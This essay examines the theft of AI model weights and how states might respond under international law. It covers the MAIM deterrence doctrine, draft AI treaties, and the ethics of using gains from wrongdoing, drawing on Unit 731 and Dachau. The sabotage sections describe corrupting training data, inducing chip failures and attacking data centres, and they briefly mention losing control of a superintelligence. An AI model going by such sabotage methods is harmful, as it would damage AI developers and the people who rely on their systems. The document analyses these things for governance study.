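The commentary in the United Nations' *Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation under this chapter* says that the first duty may not yet have been part of general international law. It treats the second duty as well established, and its examples include Manchuria, Namibia and Iraq's 1990 annexation of Kuwait.

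Stealing centrifuge designs or model weights does not come close to breaching a peremptory norm. More fundamentally, a thief may not need recognition. Other governments could reject Iraq's claim that Kuwait had legally become part of Iraq, but Pakistan's centrifuges enrich uranium whether or not anyone considers them lawful.

Non-recognition would matter more if the holder of a stolen model wanted something from other governments, such as a safety certificate or a privileged place in an AI treaty. The treaty could exclude models built on theft. A cut-off date like the NPT's would be easier to apply, but it would give states a reason to steal before the deadline.

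A voluntary version of the third duty would be more useful, because a government could refuse to supply the chips and services that keep a stolen model running. The Namibian exception would also be worth copying, to give a hospital that depended on the model time to replace it.

### Is spying unlawful?

Almost every country employs spies and punishes foreign ones. No general treaty bans spying in peacetime, and governments disagree about whether breaking into a foreign computer violates international law. According to Lawfare, France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access violates a state's sovereignty. Britain has said that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids it. Other governments judge an intrusion by its effects, such as damage to equipment or interference with government work.

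Copying weights does not damage the original, so a state that copied them would probably break international law only on the French view. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets to help their companies. The promise was not legally binding and did not cover spying for national security.

If the French view is right, the thief would owe reparation even though Article 41 does not apply. It would have to restore the previous situation as far as possible, presumably by deleting its copies, and pay for any remaining loss. The International Court of Justice could order reparation only if both states had accepted its jurisdiction.

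*Ex injuria* conflicts with the principle of effectiveness, which holds that law must eventually adapt to facts. A government that seizes power unlawfully usually gains recognition if it stays in control, because other states have to deal with whoever governs. The same reasoning supports cooperating with Pakistan. Refusing to discuss the safety of its weapons would not remove any of them and could make an accident more likely. But cooperation also shows the next government considering such a programme that it only has to hold out until other states accept the result.

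Refusing recognition for a long time can still work if there is something to give back. The United States never recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, so when they regained independence in 1991, it could treat them as the same states it had always recognised. Stolen weights would be obsolete long before such a policy succeeded.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI

A government that cannot make a rival give up a capability may try to sabotage it. Around 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges. Those centrifuges were based on the P-1, which was itself based on designs that Khan had stolen.

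Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to treat AI projects similarly. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that rushes to build it might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either risk would give rivals a reason to disable the project. If every state knows this, none should expect to finish such a project. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

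They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues put stealing a rival's weights on the second step of their escalation ladder, so a thief could present the theft as self-protection. They say they are describing how states would behave, not calling for attacks. But they also suggest that states improve their ability to sabotage AI projects so they don't have to resort to missiles. To limit the danger, they recommend that governments make the ladder clear to one another, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous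 projects from ordinary AI services.

### Could a state lawfully keep the lead?

The UN Charter forbids a state from using force on another's territory without that state's consent, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Many lawyers would also allow self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. Bombing a data centre to stop a training run would almost certainly not qualify as either kind of self-defence.

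A state injured by another state's unlawful conduct can sometimes take countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would normally be unlawful, to make the other state stop. Countermeasures must be proportionate and should be reversible where possible. The injured state normally has to demand that the other state stop first, and must end the countermeasures once it complies.

Training a powerful model does not normally break any international obligation, so another state cannot justify sabotaging it as a countermeasure. The law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen reach this conclusion about China's AI research in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, and they also reject self-defence as a justification. But they think some sabotage needs neither justification. They find no rule against cyber sabotage as such, and they doubt that poisoning a rival's training data would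 count as force. It could still be unlawful intervention if the saboteur meant to coerce the other state in matters that are its own to decide, though Corn and Jensen believe a carefully designed operation could avoid this. On the French view of sovereignty, breaking into the computers would itself be unlawful.

A lead gained through sabotage could therefore be lawful if the sabotage broke no rule. Countermeasures are a poor legal basis for keeping such a lead, because their purpose must be to make the other state comply with its obligations. If a state unlawfully copied a rival's weights, the victim could perhaps disable the servers running the copy until the thief deleted it, but it could not then disrupt the thief's own models to stay ahead.

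If the sabotage was unlawful, the saboteur would owe reparation. The law of state responsibility bases the amount on the victim's injury rather than the wrongdoer's gain, so a state that gained more than its rival lost would keep the difference.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends sabotage on broader grounds. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The article replies that those words describe the attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence, and that sabotage can be a proportionate response to it. This is persuasive if a rival is about to gain the power to defeat everyone else's nuclear deterrent. But a large training run is poor evidence that a rival intends this, since companies also train large models to sell them.

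### The main objections to MAIM

Escalation is the most serious objection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learn to resist hacking and other sabotage, missiles will be the only threat left, and firing them at a nuclear-armed state's data centre could start a nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that fully hardening a project is impractical. Underground data centres take three to five times as long to build, and insiders could still sabotage them.

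Deterrence also needs a clear limit that each side can monitor. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this among the conditions for deterrence, along with the ability and the will to carry out the threat. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but there is no agreement on when a commercial AI project becomes an intolerable danger. States have also rarely taken peacetime action as drastic as destroying a rival's data centres.

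According to the same work, this kind of deterrence requires security at the leading projects to be good enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but poor enough to let rival states in. If the Financial Times' report on OpenAI and Anthropic is right, their security is close to that level now. If they protected their weights better, as almost everyone wants them to, they would weaken the deterrence.

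MAIM also does little to stop a state from using sabotage just to get ahead. A government could disable its rival's project, call it dangerous and continue with its own. The threat of retaliation might discourage this, but only if the rival can tell who attacked it. Covert sabotage makes that difficult, because training runs often fail on their own.

### What draft AI treaties would take away

No published draft of an AI treaty appears to require a state to delete a model it trained in breach of the agreement. The proposals focus on detecting violations and taking away the chips needed for further violations.

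*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposed agreement. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly below what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A government that discovered an illegal run would have to report and halt it. A council led by the United States and China could then call for sanctions, make the offending state give up AI hardware, or recommend "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.

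Since the ban would apply to everyone, a state that sabotaged an illegal project could not lawfully use the delay to train a larger model of its own. The draft also requires the state to stop its sabotage once the threat has ended. This deals with the problem of a saboteur's lead better than MAIM does.

The draft treaty's rules on withdrawal come closest to denying a state the gains of a breach. A withdrawing state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters until it could no longer train or run systems above the treaty's limits. But it could keep the weights on a drive and run them if it later obtained chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) warns that the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which would make treaties harder to enforce. Such a fall would also make removing chips a weaker substitute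 for deleting the model.

Other proposals have similar gaps. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking licences to use chips, making chips switch themselves off and restricting trade. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that other parties could stop sharing the benefits of AI with the violator. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a treaty might need little enforcement, because rational leaders would see that a race endangered them all. This argument relies heavily on leaders agreeing about the danger. Pakistan's leaders considered India's bomb a greater threat than the consequences of building their own.

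General treaty law contains one narrow rule against profiting from a breach. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can sometimes leave a treaty because circumstances have changed fundamentally. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests Article 62 might apply if a country outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. But a state cannot invoke the article if its own breach caused the change, so a member that secretly trained a superior model could not cite the new balance of power as a reason to leave.

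A future treaty could go further and require the violator to delete the model and any others trained on its outputs. Inspectors can count chips, as they could count Libya's centrifuges, but they could never be certain that no copy of the weights survived. The clause would still be worth having, because it would give every other member a clear legal reason to stop its companies from buying or hosting the model.

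## Unit 731 and the Dachau data: using results that came from a wrong

A government that stops its companies from hosting a stolen model also stops its own citizens from using it, and some of them may need it badly. Doctors have had a similar argument since the 1940s about whether to use data that German and Japanese researchers obtained by torturing and killing prisoners. Those crimes were far graver than stealing a model, and the comparison is useful only because in both cases other people must decide whether to use something that seems valuable but came from a wrong.

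### The American deal with Unit 731

Unit 731 was a Japanese army unit that developed biological weapons near Harbin, in occupied China. Its doctors infected prisoners with plague and anthrax and dissected some of them alive. By most estimates, they killed at least 3,000 people there.

When Japan surrendered, Unit 731 destroyed its buildings and burned most of its papers. According to *Devil's deal stole justice from dead*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, the unit's commander, Shiro Ishii, asked for written immunity for himself and his associates. In return he offered, among other things, pictures from a collection of 8,000 tissue slides from autopsies of people and animals.

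American officials wanted the data and wanted to keep it from the Soviet Union. In a memo of 1 August 1947, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Memos Say U.S. Hid Japanese War Crime*, a government committee described it as the only known data from controlled experiments on how biological weapons affect people. The committee concluded that keeping the data secret would protect Ishii and his men from prosecution. Less than three weeks later, American judges at Nuremberg convicted 16 Germans, most of them doctors, in a trial about experiments on prisoners.

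The Japanese scientists received cash and other rewards as well as immunity, according to two memos by the occupation's intelligence chief that the historian Tsuneishi Keiichi found in 2005 (Reed 2023). By December 1947 the Americans had spent 250,000 yen, about $5,000 at the occupation's exchange rate. The American scientist Edwin Hill called this a pittance compared with the cost of the original research. He also wrote that American laboratories could not have obtained the information themselves "because of scruples" (excerpted in the Protection of Conscience Project's *Complicity after the fact*).

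Ishii died a free man in 1959. Other former members became professors, university presidents and heads of companies, as Yang and Wang (2026) recount in *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities*. Hisato Yoshimura, who had frozen prisoners' limbs to study frostbite, later ran a medical university in Kyoto. But the Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese officers and medical staff in 1949. The Americans may have received very little for what they gave up, since *Cultural context in medical ethics* notes that recent scholars doubt the value of Ishii's information.

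### The Dachau experiments

In 1942 and 1943 the SS doctor Sigmund Rascher and two colleagues put prisoners at the Dachau concentration camp into tanks of icy water to learn how to save German airmen who came down at sea. About 300 prisoners went through the experiments, and 80 to 90 died. American investigators found the results in captured SS files in 1945, so they did not have to promise anyone anything to get them.

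Researchers went on using the results for decades because Rascher cooled people until they died, while researchers can ethically cool a volunteer by only a couple of degrees. In 1984 the writer Kristine Moe counted at least 45 articles that drew on Nazi experiments, most of them about hypothermia. Opposition grew later in the decade, and in 1988 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency removed Nazi data on phosgene, a poisonous gas, from one of its studies after 22 of the agency's scientists objected.

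In 1990 the surgeon Robert Berger concluded in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that scientific reasons alone were enough to reject the Dachau data, which made much of the argument over using them unnecessary. He showed that Rascher's team had followed no orderly plan and had left out basic facts such as the victims' ages and how well fed they were. Their reports contradicted one another about the body temperature at which people died. Berger also found signs that Rascher had made up results. Rascher's history makes this plausible, since the SS arrested him in 1944 for offences that included fraud, and he and his wife had passed off other people's babies as their own.

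It makes sense to check reliability first, as Berger did, because nobody needs an ethical theory to reject bad data. But this will not settle every case, because tests can show that a stolen AI model works well.

### The Vienna Protocol

Eduard Pernkopf, a committed Nazi who ran the University of Vienna's anatomy institute, produced an atlas of the human body so detailed that some surgeons still prefer it to modern ones. A university inquiry found in 1998 that his institute had received the bodies of at least 1,377 people the Nazis had executed. Nobody can identify most of the people in the paintings.

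The university had already written to libraries in 1997 to warn them that the atlas might show victims of the regime. It left them to decide "whether and in what way" to use it, according to *Body of evidence*, written by staff at a library that moved its copies to a historical collection. The letter was honest, but it gave no help to a surgeon who needed the atlas during an operation. The American nerve surgeon Susan Mackinnon once consulted the atlas while operating because she could not find the nerve causing her patient's pain.

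Joseph Polak, a rabbi and Holocaust survivor, answered the surgeons' question in his 2017 guidance, the Vienna Protocol. Jewish law puts saving a life above almost every other duty, so Polak reasoned that most authorities would allow a surgeon to use the atlas to help a patient. He required users to disclose exactly what the drawings are, which gives the dead some of the dignity they are owed.

A warning of this kind is easy to give. *Before thalidomide* describes one that *The Lancet* printed in December 1943, in its review of a German paper on typhus vaccines. The reviewer observed that the SS officer named as the paper's author knew the exact day several hundred people had caught the disease, and left readers "to make their own deductions". Polak's compromise also had an advantage that American officials lacked in 1947. Using an old copy of the atlas enriches nobody responsible for it,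 because Pernkopf died in 1955 and the publisher stopped printing it in the 1990s.

### Does it matter if the wrongdoer still profits?

Opponents of using such results worry that users become complicit in the wrong. *Indignity of Nazi data* draws on Thomas Aquinas's nine ways of sharing in another person's wrong, which include flattering the wrongdoer and failing to denounce the wrong. A researcher who cited Rascher after his death could not help him, and could avoid both faults by stating plainly what Rascher had done. American officials paid Ishii and protected him from prosecution, so denouncing his crimes would not have been enough to avoid complicity. Those officials come close to the old legal definition of an accessory after the fact, someone who knows of a serious crime and helps the criminal.

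Another worry is that using the results encourages people to commit similar wrongs. This worry is fairly weak when the wrongdoer is dead, although a future researcher might still hope for fame. It is much stronger when the wrongdoer is rewarded. Criminals can learn from Ishii to keep their records secret and trade them for immunity, and a thief holding a valuable model could try the same.

Using the results can disrespect victims whether or not the wrongdoer is still alive. Survivors have disagreed about whether it does, and much depends on whether users acknowledge the victims or treat them as anonymous data. Paying the perpetrators is a further insult. When 180 Chinese victims of Japan's germ warfare sued in Tokyo in 1997, the court eventually accepted that the attacks had happened but awarded no compensation.

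The best argument for using the results is that they might save lives, and a patient's need is the same whether or not the wrongdoer profits. This argument justifies rewarding the wrongdoer only if there is no other way to get the results. At Nuremberg, prosecutors had the Dachau results and still put doctors on trial. American officials wanted Ishii's data largely for military reasons, so saving lives was not their main motive.

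Defenders add that throwing the results away does nothing for the victims. This is true of the people who died at Dachau, but less true of a company whose model was stolen, because the company is still in business and may win back customers if the thief's product disappears.

### What do innocent beneficiaries owe?

A surgeon who uses Pernkopf's atlas has wronged nobody, so any duty would have to come from the benefit itself. Butt's *On Benefiting from Injustice* argues that there can be such a duty. He imagines four farmers on an island who each need 200 kilos of a root crop a year. One secretly tries to divert an underground river towards her own land but bungles it. Her crop and one neighbour's fail, while another neighbour's doubles to 400 kilos. The fourth farmer is unaffected and grows 700 kilos by working from dawn to dusk. The culprit then dies, and the neighbour with no crop will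 starve unless somebody helps. The fourth farmer has the most to spare, but Butt thinks the duty should fall on the one whose crop doubled because of the diversion.

His reason is that people who condemn a wrong should be willing to undo its effects. Someone who condemns a theft but keeps the proceeds does not seem to mean it.

The philosopher Robert Fullinwider had objected with an example in which a man's enemy switches a note, so that builders the man has paid in advance pave his neighbour's driveway instead. It seems unfair to make the neighbour pay for work he never ordered. Butt replies that the neighbour may owe something without owing the full price. If the work cost £500 but was worth only £200 to him, he owes at most £200, and nothing if the enemy pays. An innocent beneficiary should therefore never end up worse off than if the wrong had not happened.

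Goodin and Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, demand more. They imagine a man who discovers at 50 that his father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. They think he should give up what he gained, even if a fire has destroyed the waiting list and he cannot tell which of 1,000 rejected applicants lost the place. If he is 30 per cent sure that there was a bribe, and his education was worth $100,000 to him, he might give up $30,000. A company that suspects its model descends from a stolen one could make the same calculation.

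They allow some exceptions. A fortune is not tainted just because its owner met a business partner while sheltering from the smoke of a terrorist attack. People may also sometimes keep a gain if separating it from what they earned themselves would cause serious damage.

Avia Pasternak argues that people who knowingly take a benefit they could have refused may owe victims more than they gained. Her example is a company that knowingly buys from a factory whose bosses violate their workers' rights. Unterreiner, in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, finds this too broad, because an anti-smoking campaigner also chooses a career that depends on the harm tobacco companies do. Unterreiner would penalise only people who mainly intend to use the injustice for their own gain. That rightly exempts the campaigner, but a company's intentions are hard to prove. It is usually easier to show when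 the company learned of the wrong.

Other philosophers think that benefiting from injustice is just a matter of luck. Knight (2013), in *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck*, points out that Butt's windfall farmer was lucky and the starving one unlucky. If luck is what matters, a bystander who is equally well off because of natural talent has as much duty to help as the windfall farmer, and someone who is equally poor through nobody's fault has as strong a claim to be helped as the starving farmer.

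Huseby (2015), in *Should the beneficiaries pay?*, rejects the principle outright. *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) takes the middle position that innocent beneficiaries have a strong duty to give up their gains only if some further factor is present.

Knight's argument mainly changes who should receive the money, so it does not let lucky people keep everything. It works well for gains that have spread through a whole economy, but less well for a particular thing that has passed from one person to another. If someone unknowingly inherits a stolen painting, it should go back to the owner, even if the owner is rich and many other people need the money more. Stolen weights are more like the painting, but a drug discovered with them is harder to classify.

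### Hypothetical: a drug found with a stolen model

Suppose a biotech firm steals the weights of a chemistry model and uses them to find a drug for a fatal lung disease that has no other treatment. The model's owner would have charged $10 million for this use. The firm spends $20 million on laboratory work, then licenses the drug for $60 million to a manufacturer that doesn't know about the theft. After paying for the licence, the trials and a factory, the manufacturer makes a profit of $100 million. Its next-best project would have made $70 million.

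The thief has therefore gained $40 million and the manufacturer $30 million, while the owner has lost a $10 million fee. The theories lead to different conclusions when applied to the innocent parties.

| | Butt | Goodin and Barry | Pasternak | Knight's luck view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Keep the drug, and owe money only if nobody else can pay the owner | Keep the drug, because giving it up would cost far too much | Owe no penalty, because refusing would mean dying | Owe the owner nothing, because their illness was already bad luck |
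| Manufacturer that does not know | Up to $10 million, if the thief cannot pay | $30 million, less any serious hardship | At most $30 million | Should share its luck with people who are worse off, not especially with the owner |
| Manufacturer that finds out and keeps selling | The same | At least the same | Possibly more than it gained | The same |

None of these theories would take the drug away from patients. The philosopher David Miller described a harder case, in which someone steals medicine from one sick person to save another who needs it more urgently. Bashshar Haydar thinks the person saved owes the victim some compensation. But the model's owner, unlike that victim, still has what was stolen. Even if the thief and the manufacturer both went bankrupt, the unpaid $10 million divided among 20,000 patients would be only $500 each, and it would be kinder to let the owner bear the loss.

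The thief cannot appeal to any of these limits, because they protect people who did nothing wrong. Paying the owner $10 million would still leave the thief with $30 million. Goodin and Barry treat such gains like the proceeds of crime, which nobody may keep even after compensating the victim. Knight agrees that any plausible luck-based view must stop people from benefiting themselves through theft. It is harder to decide who should receive the $30 million. Giving it to the owner would be a windfall, but would also create a reason for the owner to investigate and sue. A court could instead use the money to lower the price of the drug.

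The manufacturer's position changes when it learns of the theft. It has built a factory in good faith, and courts sometimes let innocent recipients of mistaken payments keep money they have already relied on. Pasternak's penalty could apply to later sales, but if it were too high, the manufacturer might stop making the drug. A modest royalty to the owner would be better for everyone except the thief. A manufacturer that deliberately avoided asking how the thief found the drug would deserve less sympathy. *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing* argues that people can lose their innocence by planning to profit from a wrong, even if they took no part in it.

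The owner has a good claim to its $10 million and to the deletion of the thief's copy. Deleting the copy would not hurt patients, because chemists can make the drug from its formula without the model. The owner has a much weaker claim to the drug, which it did not discover and might never have looked for. Its claim to money would be larger if it had been developing a similar drug, because it could then have lost sales.

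### Deciding use, profit and credit separately

Medicines regulators decide whether to approve a drug mainly based on its safety and effectiveness. Courts decide who keeps the money from it, and journals and prize committees decide who gets the credit. A regulator can therefore approve a drug developed with stolen model weights or computing power without rewarding the thief.

Something similar happened with a hepatitis C drug. In 2016 a jury ordered the drug company Gilead to pay its rival Merck $200 million for infringing patents on treatments for the disease. The judge then cancelled the award because one of Merck's lawyers had improperly joined a confidential call about the drug with the company that developed it, later worked on Merck's patent claims, and gave false testimony about the call. An appeals court agreed in 2018 that Merck could not enforce the patents against Gilead, and patients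 could still get the drug.

Credit is a separate matter. A paper about the hypothetical drug should disclose that the researchers used a stolen model, just as Polak wanted surgeons to disclose what Pernkopf's drawings are. The author list should stay accurate, as with Keyu Tian's disputed NeurIPS paper, but a committee could refuse the researchers a prize without affecting any patient.

Use and profit are harder to separate when the public can get the result only by paying the wrongdoer, as American officials believed was the case with Ishii. This problem does not arise with a published result, and an American company that runs a Chinese model's published weights may pay the developer nothing. If the result is a patented drug, many countries can use compulsory licensing, in which the government lets other companies make the drug and sets the payment. That payment normally goes to the patent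 holder, so a court would also have to redirect it from the thief to the model's owner.
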